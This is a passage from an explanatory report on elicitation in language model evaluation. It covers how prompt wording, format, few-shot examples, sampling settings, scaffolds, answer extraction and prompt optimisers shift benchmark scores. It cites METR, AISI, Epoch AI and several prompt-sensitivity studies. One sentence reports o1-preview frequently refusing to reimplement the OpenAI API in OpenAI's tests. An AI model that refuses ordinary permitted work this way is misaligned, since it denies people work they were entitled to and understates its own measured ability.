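# Prompt Engineering and Hyperparameter Adjustment as Elicitation Methods in Language Model Evaluation

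## What elicitation is and which settings an evaluator can change

In language model testing, elicitation means adjusting the prompt, the run settings or (lightly) the weights of a trained model so that a test shows the ability the model has. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly producing the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The prompt is the text the model is given, and the weights are the numbers inside it that were set during training. To find out how good a model is at something like chemistry or repairing software, evaluators run it on a benchmark, a collection of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the results. They usually publish the percentage it got right as its score.

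A low score is hard to interpret because it doesn't distinguish a model that can't do the tasks from one that can but failed for some other reason. The instructions may have been ambiguous, or the model may have run out of tokens, refused, or put its answer where the marking program didn't check.

In the late summer of 2024, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests whether new models could pose catastrophic risks, about two weeks with versions of o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first models to reason at length before answering. METR tested them as agents on multi-step tasks, which requires a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card*, o1-preview did worse in METR's simple baseline scaffold than publicly available models. It struggled to use the tools and respond to feedback, although its plans and one-step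 code seemed better than theirs. METR then adapted the scaffold so that o1-preview advised other models and the agent selected among several options at each step. The new agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did in the baseline scaffold.

Nobody retrained o1-preview between the two results. Still, not all of the difference is hidden ability in o1-preview, since other models did part of the work and choosing among several options uses extra computation. The adaptations had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the baseline scaffold suited o1-preview unusually badly. METR thought that even the better result understated the model's ability, because only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do. In its later work on the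 length of task that models can complete, METR ran most models in one standard scaffold but modified it slightly for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

Some failures have even less to do with ability. In OpenAI's own tests, o1-preview frequently refused to reimplement the OpenAI API, which lowered its success rate on some subtasks whether or not it could have written the code. Anthropic found that as many as 6% of tasks in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model. Anthropic's system was shutting down any container (the sealed environment in which a task runs) as soon as the container exceeded its stated resources.

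### What counts as elicitation

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives a definition that many evaluators would recognise. The institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body for advanced models, and it describes elicitation experiments as ones that unlock or enhance a model's latent abilities after training, in order to understand its capability profile as well as possible. Its list of techniques is broad:

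- prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break a task into parts
- external tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- several candidate answers, from which the evaluator or a program picks the best
- an agent scaffold that guides the model through repeated refinement or decision-making
- several copies of the model that criticise or debate one another

Tools and scaffolds also elicit ability, and in the o1-preview case the scaffold accounted for most of the visible gain. This report covers prompts and settings, and discusses scaffolds only where they can't be separated from these, as is often the case in agent tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out that a scaffold carries its own prompt templates and sampling settings. An evaluator who swaps one scaffold for another therefore changes all of these at once.

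The settings are hyperparameters, which in machine learning are values that a person chooses, as opposed to weights that the model learns. The term first applied to training choices, such as how large a step to take at each update, but evaluators now also use it for the choices they make when running a finished model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that includes AISI, calls the choices made when running a model "inference settings" in its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It calls the full set of procedures, from choosing items to scoring, the "evaluation protocol".

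A January 2026 draft on benchmark practice from the US standards agency NIST, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls capability elicitation. AISI and the Network also differ on how much ability elicitation should bring out. AISI wants to find the upper limit of what a model can do, because a skilled or malicious user might find it too. The Network's definition only requires elicitation to bring out ability to the level that matters for the question, which might be how the model performs in ordinary use.

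The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator obtained and the score that better elicitation would have obtained:

gap = score with better elicitation − score obtained

The evaluator knows only the second term on the right at the time of publication. If somebody later finds a better prompt or setting, the gap was at least as large as the resulting improvement, and it may be larger. For example, the gap in METR's first o1-preview result was at least as large as the improvement from the adapted scaffold. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn previously latent abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

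More elicitation does not always make a score more accurate. An evaluator who repeatedly adjusts a prompt against the same questions may end up with one that works well on those questions but on few others, and the score will then be too high. METR's procedure lets evaluators correct easily fixable failures during the test. According to METR's *Resources*, the result may be too low if some fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure, and too high if evaluators excuse a real failure.

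### One question through the whole run

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is about as simple as a modern benchmark gets. Suppose one question is which of four reactions yields a certain compound, and the correct option is C. The question and the options are fixed, but the evaluator can change nearly everything else.

The run starts with the prompt template, the fixed text and layout into which a program inserts each item. Epoch AI compared four widely used implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that no two agreed:

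| Implementation | What the template asks for | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | The correct answer, with step-by-step thinking | None | 0.0 (for models reached over an API) |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line in a set form with the letter | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
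| Groq's openbench | A last line in a set form with the letter | A one-sentence instruction to be helpful | 0.5 |

Two of the templates include an instruction to write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before the answer, and two don't. The evaluator can also put few-shot examples (solved questions of the same kind) before the question. The system message is a separate block of instructions that comes before the question.

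Next the program sends the prompt to the model, usually through a provider, a company that hosts the model. The evaluator can choose the provider, the interface, the maximum length of a reply, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and for every model the score depended on the provider. Some providers returned empty or truncated replies, and others enforced a lower limit on length than they advertised. Epoch AI counted a sample as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries. It does not do this for its published scores, so the comparison makes unreliable providers look worse than they would in a normal evaluation. The interface can matter as much as the provider. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage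 points between its own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use.

To produce each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one. The sampling settings control this draw. A low temperature concentrates it on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly, while top-k and top-p exclude unlikely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, but the International Network warns that outputs still vary between runs, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

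Most of the tokens a reasoning model generates are reasoning. It may write thousands of them before it chooses an option, and it samples each one the same way as the tokens in its answer. An evaluator can change the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons, and the token budget, which is the most tokens it may use on the task. If the budget runs out before the model finishes reasoning, there is no answer to mark. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, and some providers don't allow that many. With another provider, the effort setting didn't reach the model correctly, and the model scored the same at all three levels of effort. An evaluator who saw only those scores might have concluded that reasoning doesn't help.

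Then a program has to extract the answer from the reply. For GPQA-Diamond, it usually searches for a pattern, such as the word "Answer" followed by a letter. If the model works out the chemistry but ends its reply with "so the third reaction is the right one", a strict pattern finds no letter and the item counts as wrong. To make this less likely, the evaluator can loosen the pattern or ask for the format more firmly in the template.

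The last step is scoring. A single attempt at a multiple-choice item is simple to score because it has one correct letter. With several attempts, the evaluator must also choose how to combine the results. Suppose the correct answer is C and four attempts give A, C, A and A. The average over attempts is 25%. A majority vote returns A, so the item scores zero. Under pass@4, which counts an item as correct if at least one of four attempts is correct, it scores full marks. Coding tasks are usually scored with automatic tests, and a second language model often grades replies to open-ended questions, so the choice of grader can also change the score.

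Elicitation mostly concerns the steps that shape what the model writes. For that reason, the International Network wants the scoring criteria and graders to be the same for every model in a comparison, but allows prompts and inference settings to differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do.

Not all of these choices matter in every evaluation. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread of about twelve questions and no wider than the variation between runs of a single implementation. Agent test scores are more sensitive to the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model.

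### The estimate of five to twenty times the training compute

AISI says that elicitation techniques can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The likely source is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, whose summary has the same two numbers. They were trying to compare techniques that people had tested on quite different benchmarks, where ten points on one test might mean much more than ten points on another. So they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model with training compute *C* and measure its performance with the technique. Then estimate *C′*, the compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well. The gain is

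compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

On two sets of mathematical word problems, asking Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model for a chain of thought improved its score by more than moving up to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their training compute is roughly the ratio of their sizes, about 9. The gain from chain of thought was therefore equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute, though each answer took up to ten times as much computation. Few-shot examples were equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, where a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with examples beat the 175-billion-parameter version without them. On two other benchmarks, they were equivalent to about a twofold increase.

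Davidson and colleagues wrote that most of the techniques gave more than a fivefold gain and some more than a twentyfold gain. AISI's phrasing presents these results as a range, but they weren't one, and many of the individual figures are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched other people's published results for cases where a small model with the technique outperformed a larger one without it. Each case showed only that the gain was at least the ratio between the two. They had little confidence in any single figure and rather more in the overall picture.

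The survey's estimate is also not specific to prompts and settings. It covers five categories: prompting, tools, scaffolds, methods for choosing among candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. One entry in the last category used about 10% as much compute as the original training, which is hard to call light. The paper also acknowledges a selection problem, since people who invent a technique may report it on the benchmarks where it does best. And a large gain can mean that extra training does little for that benchmark, so matching even a small improvement would take an enormous amount of compute.

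The figure is best read as a historical estimate, mostly from models of the GPT-3 and PaLM generation. It is good evidence that elicitation could matter a great deal for those models, but it gives little reason to add a fixed allowance to a score from 2026. Current reasoning models write a chain of thought without a special prompt, so they already do part of what evaluators once had to elicit. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting may have started shrinking as early as 2023, when Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate with results from more recent models and found smaller gains.

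## How wording, format and examples change a score

Evaluators use the term "prompt sensitivity" for how much a score changes when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Studies of earlier and smaller models found that two prompts with the same meaning could produce scores tens of points apart. The variation was smaller in Epoch AI's test of gpt-oss, where different prompts and temperatures changed the average GPQA-Diamond score by no more than six points.

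The change can be tiny. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give an example in which the question and the options stay the same:

```
Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?
Answers:
A. chickens
B. dogs
C. frogs
D. turtles
Answer:
```

```
Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?
ANSWERS:
A. chickens
B. dogs
C. frogs
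D. turtles
Answer:
```

The model chose B, the correct answer, with "Answers" but A with "ANSWERS". A human test-taker would probably not notice the difference, but a model receives text as tokens, and the two spellings are different tokens, which slightly changes everything the model computes afterwards.

### Separators and layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of layout alone. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent formats. Each field has a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separators, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the numbering of options. The wording, the instruction, the few-shot examples and their order stayed fixed.

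They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, sampled ten formats for each, and ran them on several open models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families. Their measure was the spread:

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. It was at least 15 points for a fifth of the tasks in every LLaMA-2 setting, and over 70 for several tasks. In one task, which involved sorting passages into four types of stereotype, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 4% with a colon after "passage" and "answer" and 83% without the colons. Guessing would have given about 25%, so something about the format with colons pushed the model towards wrong answers.

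Sclar and colleagues found no general rule about which formats work. Changing the descriptors from capitals to lower case raised accuracy by ten points in one task, but the reverse change raised it by seven points in another. When they made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, which is what chance would give. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points with a different format.

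Spread can only grow as the evaluator tries more formats, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of formats. Going from ten formats to twenty would raise the spread by at least five points in about 17% of tasks. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 for GPT-3.5, the one closed model in the study. Several later studies instead use the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, which doesn't keep growing with the number of formats and gives less weight to one very bad format.

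### The choice and order of examples

An evaluator who uses few-shot examples has to decide which solved questions to include and in what order, and the order alone can change the score. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. They took four short reviews labelled as positive or negative and put them before each test item in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy was over 85% with some orders and around 50%, which is chance level, with others.

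With most of the bad example orders, the model gave far too many items the same label. It may well have been able to tell a good review from a bad one, but the examples had biased it so strongly towards one label that its answers didn't reflect this. Larger models were less affected on this task, though not on every task, and adding more examples didn't reliably help.

Good orders didn't carry over between models either. One order gave 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Across all 24 orders, the scores of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models in the study had a rank correlation of only 0.05, so the best order for one was almost no help in predicting the best order for the other.

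A more recent study, *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found much smaller effects. For each task, it tested every combination of ten sets of examples and ten orders on 500 test items, so the effect of order could be separated from the effect of the examples chosen. The models were open ones of up to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points and changing the examples gave 2.3, so order mattered nearly as much as the choice of examples. For GPT-5-nano, the figures were 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for choice.

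A standard deviation can't be compared directly with the 35-point range in the earlier study. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 24 orders will be about four standard deviations apart, or eight points here. That is a large improvement on 2021, but still enough to reverse a close comparison. An order that worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did no better than a random order on the harder MATH benchmark.

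### Politeness, pressure and personas

Folk advice about prompts includes saying please, threatening the model, offering it a tip and telling it that it is an expert. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested politeness in *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton business school. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 100 times per prompt, because answers can differ between runs. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

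Tone made almost no difference to scores over the whole benchmark. The only significant result among six comparisons was that the number of questions GPT-4o mini answered correctly in most attempts rose by a few when the prompt was polite. Tone mattered much more on some individual questions. GPT-4o answered one question correctly 61 percentage points more often with one of the two phrasings, and another 63 points more often with the other. These were the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 attempts per phrasing, differences that large are very unlikely to be luck. The effects ran in both directions and cancelled out in the average. They were also of little use for raising the score, because nobody could predict which phrasing would suit which question.

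The repeated attempts also showed an effect of answer format that would have been harder to see in an ordinary score. The baseline prompt told the model to reply in a set form ("The correct answer is ..."). GPT-4o answered about 30% of the questions correctly on all 100 attempts with that instruction, and about 22% without it. But the share it answered correctly on at least 51 attempts was nearly the same, at 47% and 46%. So the instruction made the model's replies more reliable without changing which questions it usually got right. The lower reliability without the instruction could be due to occasional mistakes by the model, or to a marking program that occasionally failed to find the answer.

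Other work on politeness has produced conflicting results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Dobariya and Kumar found in 2025 that blunt and even rude prompts did slightly better than polite ones with GPT-4o on a multiple-choice benchmark. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o on 570 questions, with ten runs for each tone. The averages for its polite, very polite and sycophantic prompts all lay between 88.5% and 88.7%, while single runs with the very polite prompt ranged from 87.7% to 89.8%. An evaluator who ran each of these prompts only once could easily have mistaken variation between runs for an effect of tone.

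*Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) studied ten models that take images or video as well as text. Its 61 types of prompt include one that warns of a "strict penalty" for a wrong answer and one that offers a $100 tip for a flawless one. For certain models, accuracy varied by up to 15% across all the prompts. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, it varied noticeably even among prompts of the same category, including the penalties and the incentives, so the exact wording of a threat or a tip seems to matter as well as its presence.

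Not all of that is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, though. One of the personas is a careless student who overlooks details and makes frequent mistakes, so a model that scores worse after this prompt is following instructions. Another prompt gives a 25% chance that the answer is A, which could reasonably affect a guess. When Ismithdeen and colleagues added a neutral persona to otherwise identical prompts, it made a negligible difference.

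Expert personas might lower scores. The blog post *Are you using persona prompts with AI?* (2026) summarises a University of Southern California study that tested them on six models. The personas improved tone and adherence to a format but lowered accuracy on factual questions. If this result holds up, opening a chemistry test with "You are a world-class chemist" may lower the score.

### Correct answers that count as wrong

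When the marking program can't find the answer in a reply, it counts the item as wrong. A new prompt can cause this by changing how the model phrases its reply, even if the answer stays the same.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the most likely diagnosis in JSON, a structured text format, under the key "answer". The model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After Alkaeed replaced some words in the prompt, the model chose the same diagnosis but put it under the key "My answer is". A program that looks for the key "answer" would miss it. If some prompts cause this more often than others, the score will depend on the prompt even though the model's answers don't.

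Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. They tested four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. They had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates that differed in wording, option labels and how they asked for the answer. They scored the replies with each benchmark's usual automatic method and again with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

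On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, which means the usual method detected almost none of the model's ability with the worst template.

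Hua and colleagues also checked whether different templates put the models in the same order. For two templates and *K* models, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's rank under one template and its rank under the other. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of templates rose from about 0.3 to 0.92 for the four open models on ARC-Challenge. With four models, swapping two neighbours already lowers the correlation to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that at least 59% of the pairs of templates agreed on the ranking exactly.

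The other benchmarks show how far this generalises. Each row below compares the two methods on the same models:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

ARC-Challenge is the most favourable case. On GPQA-Diamond the judge helped, but rankings still changed a good deal from one template to the next. That may be because small models score so close together on such hard questions that a slight change can reorder them. On MATH the judge made no difference, because the usual method already simplified expressions and checked whether two answers were mathematically equivalent. So a well-written marking program can be as stable as a model judge.

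On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the judge replaced the usual method, log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and counts the most probable one as its choice. This can go wrong if the model would have started its reply with something else, such as "The correct answer is". The options then share the small probability that remains, and the most probable one may not be the answer that the model was about to give. The ARC-Challenge result is evidence against log-likelihood scoring of chat models. It is weaker evidence about the tests that most people now run on closed models, where the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer.

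*Flaw or Artifact?* does not overturn the results that Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023. Most of the models they tested had no instruction tuning (training to follow requests), whereas all of those in *Flaw or Artifact?* did. Sclar and colleagues also compared two scoring methods and found large shifts in accuracy under both. A single small change of format shifted accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they required the reply to begin with the exact answer, and in 11% when they compared probabilities.

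### Sensitivity that better scoring does not remove

To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The people agreed closely with the judge. By their marks, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% with Gemma-2 on GPQA-Diamond. On the other 48%, the template affected whether the model got the question right. Because people marked these answers, faulty extraction can't explain the changes. Hua and colleagues treat these figures as evidence of stability, but they are also compatible with the Wharton result, in which large effects on single questions mostly disappear from the total score.

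In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen and colleagues did a similar check, comparing their answer-extraction program with a human reader on two models. The program and the reader agreed in more than 99% of cases, so extraction errors can't account for much of the variation in those models' scores.

The type of question matters too. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual multiple-choice questions with survey items about politics and values, where no answer is correct. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at a temperature of zero and always required the model to pick one labelled option. For each item and each type of change, they calculated

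consistency = variants that gave the most common answer / all variants

A consistency of 1 means that the model gave the same answer every time. It says nothing about whether that answer was right.

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
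| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Different option labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Separators, spacing and capitals | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Order of options | 0.49 | 0.33 |

Changing the wording did little harm. Changing the layout and labels did more, especially on belief-style questions. This may be because a factual question has a right answer that can keep the model's response steady, while a survey item gives it little to go on, so it might treat the layout as a hint. Kamal and colleagues conclude that a single answer to a political question doesn't show a stable belief unless it stays the same when the prompt changes.

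The figures for option order need more caution than the rest because the paper doesn't make clear whether it converted the letters of shuffled options back to the originals, as it did for substituted labels. A model that picks "dogs" as option B and again as option D is consistent, even though its letter has changed. If the paper compared only the letters, the figures in the last row are much too low. Without that row, average consistency is 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for belief-style ones, so the main finding still holds, but with a smaller gap. Models do show position effects, but they may be modest. Alkaeed cites an experiment by Guan and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 2.8% when the answer choices changed places.

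Alkaeed's results are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised medical models on 100 exam questions per condition. Changing the structure of the prompt lowered the share of valid responses from 98–99% to 93–95%. The conclusion describes this as a fall in accuracy, but its figures are close to those for valid responses, and the paper notes that a response is not always clinically correct. Some of the changes also altered the meaning of the question. For example, one replaced "auscultation", an examination, with "stethoscope", an instrument. A clinician who rephrased a question might get a different answer from a current model, but these results don't show how often.

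There is the least evidence about the strongest models. The newest model in *Flaw or Artifact?* dates from April 2025, and most of the work from 2026 uses small open models or GPT-4o. The trend from 2021 to 2025 suggests that the best current models are less sensitive than any of these models, but this is an extrapolation.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Two studies from 2026 look inside models to find out why equivalent prompts lead to different outputs. Qin and colleagues split a model's output into the contributions of different combinations of words. Take the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. The joint contribution of the two words is

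*I*(green, hand) = *v*(green, hand) − *v*(green) − *v*(hand) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the log-odds that the model gives to the correct next word when it can see only the words in brackets. If the pair adds nothing beyond what each word adds separately, *I* is zero. The same calculation works for any number of words, and the contributions add up exactly to the model's output. Qin and colleagues calculated them for the words of a question and its options under one template, repeated this under a template with different capitals or separators, and measured how much the important contributions had changed.

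In the case studies, 60–80% of the important contributions reversed direction or changed greatly in size even when the final answer stayed the same. Across 50 open models, larger models and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive. Dense models were also less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only part of the network. Few-shot examples also reduced sensitivity, and the first one usually made the most difference.

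This measure describes internal stability, so it can't be used to predict how many points a score might move. It correlates with how often a model gives the same answer under different templates. It may also explain why the answers to only some questions change: if the contributions shift with each template, an answer with a large lead will stay the same, but one with a small lead may not.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approach the problem with a Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating how a function changes over a short distance. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers, or vector. Call the vectors for two equivalent prompts *h*₀ and *h*₁. The later layers turn each vector into a log-probability for the correct next token. If the vectors are close together, then

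change in log-probability ≈ gradient · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

The gradient describes how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in the vector changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a product of this kind can never be larger than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together:

|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

If a model pulled equivalent prompts together as it processed them, the right-hand side would shrink and the two outputs would have to be nearly the same. Liu and Chu show that an image classifier does something like this, moving pictures of the same kind closer together through much of its depth. They saw the opposite in language models with up to four billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors for two equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Typing errors pushed the vectors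 further apart than paraphrases did, probably because a typing error breaks a word into different tokens.

The account is plausible, but a high upper limit only allows a large change and does not cause one. The approximation is also accurate only over short distances, and 70 may not be short. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled all of the classifier's vectors to the same length, so no distance could exceed 2. The distances in the language model had no such cap, so part of their growth may come from the vectors getting longer in later layers.

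Liu and Chu tested the cause directly by forcing the two prompts' vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This confirms that these vectors carry the difference between the prompts. But making them equal leaves later layers with less information to distinguish the prompts, so some fall was to be expected whatever had made the vectors differ.

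## Searching for better prompts by hand and by algorithm

Nobody can reliably predict which wording, format or examples will suit a given model, so an evaluator has to search for a better prompt. To search by hand, the evaluator runs the model on a few items, reads the transcripts, works out what went wrong, changes the prompt and runs the items again. These items form the tuning set. The reported score should come from a separate evaluation set kept unseen during the search.

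### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

The hard part is deciding what to do about a failure. An evaluator who fixes nothing will understate the model's ability, while one who fixes everything ends up doing part of the test for it. METR's elicitation guidelines therefore divide failures into three classes:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small fix for one set of tasks will work on nearly all others. An example is a bug in the scaffold that cuts off part of the task instructions. The evaluator should correct every such failure, even on the evaluation set, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, by patching the run and continuing from there, or by counting the run as a success.
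- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator should try in good faith to reduce them on the tuning set, but leave any that appear on the evaluation set.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that could cause problems on other tasks. An agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to check less could lead to mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator can either correct these failures wherever they appear, or try to fix them on the tuning set and treat any that remain as real.

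The evaluator can stop searching once they have dealt with all the spurious failures on the tuning set and either every other major type of failure or the five most important causes. In the second case, new types of failure should be emerging as the old ones disappear.

Some failures are hard to classify. For failures caused by a model's habits, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the model consistently errs in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the failure would count as spurious, but if it errs in both directions, it would not.

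METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not run a full evaluation this way, and it had no experiments showing that the classes are distinct or behave as expected. The riskiest rule is probably the one that lets an evaluator count a failed run as a success, because someone has to judge that the model would otherwise have finished. METR proposes that a third party check the transcripts, but this review concentrates on runs the evaluator marked as failures, so it is better at catching scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

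*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes an unusually detailed record of a manual search. Its lead author, an experienced prompt engineer, wanted a model to flag posts on a Reddit forum that showed entrapment, a feeling of having no way out that helps to predict a suicidal crisis. He had 121 labelled posts to work with, and spent about 20 hours on 47 recorded steps. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment) with recall (the share of posts showing entrapment that the model flags):

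F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At first the score was zero because the model's replies weren't in a usable form. It often gave mental health advice instead of a label, which METR would probably call a spurious failure. The engineer avoided this by switching to another version of GPT-4. His first working prompt caught every post that showed entrapment, but three quarters of the posts it flagged were false alarms. By the end F1 had reached 0.53, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.38. He often had to try several worse prompts before he found a better one. Rerunning a prompt could change F1 by 0.04, nearly as much as he gained by adding ten solved examples.

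In one change, he told the model to count only explicit statements of entrapment. This narrower definition eventually helped raise F1, but it was clinically wrong, because people can show entrapment without stating it.

### How prompt optimisers work

A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes prompts, scores them on data and keeps the best. In symbols, it looks for

*p*\* = argmax over *p* of (1/*n*) Σ *μ*(*f*(*x*ᵢ; *p*), *y*ᵢ)

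where *f*(*x*ᵢ; *p*) is the model's reply to item *x*ᵢ with prompt *p*, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer, *μ* is the metric and *n* is the number of tuning items. The model's weights stay fixed and the optimiser doesn't need access to them, so this also works with closed models. The difficulty is that there is no end of possible prompts, and scoring each one properly takes *n* runs.

Three widely used optimisers deal with this in different ways:

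| Optimiser | What it takes in | What it scores | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped examples with random search | A starting prompt, tuning items and a metric | Random sets of solved examples | After a fixed number of sets |
| MIPROv2 | The same, plus a model that proposes instructions | Combinations of instructions and examples | After a fixed number of trials |
| GEPA | A starting prompt, tuning items, a metric, feedback in words and a model that reflects on failures | Revised instructions | When it has used up its budget of runs |

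Bootstrapping takes few-shot examples from a model's own successful runs. The optimiser runs the model on tuning items and keeps the runs that end in a correct answer, including any intermediate steps. It then puts random selections of these runs into the prompt, scores each selection and returns the best one, leaving the instruction unchanged.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2, which searches over instructions as well as examples. MIPRO bootstraps several sets of examples, then prompts a second model to write candidate instructions from a summary of the data, some successful examples, and earlier prompts with their scores. Testing every combination would take too much compute, so MIPRO uses Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model estimates from the scores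 so far which combinations look promising, and MIPRO tries one on a small random batch and updates the estimates with the result. At regular intervals, it takes the combination with the best average score and tests it on the full tuning set. Its weakness is that it chooses among instructions written at the start and can't use the results to write better ones.

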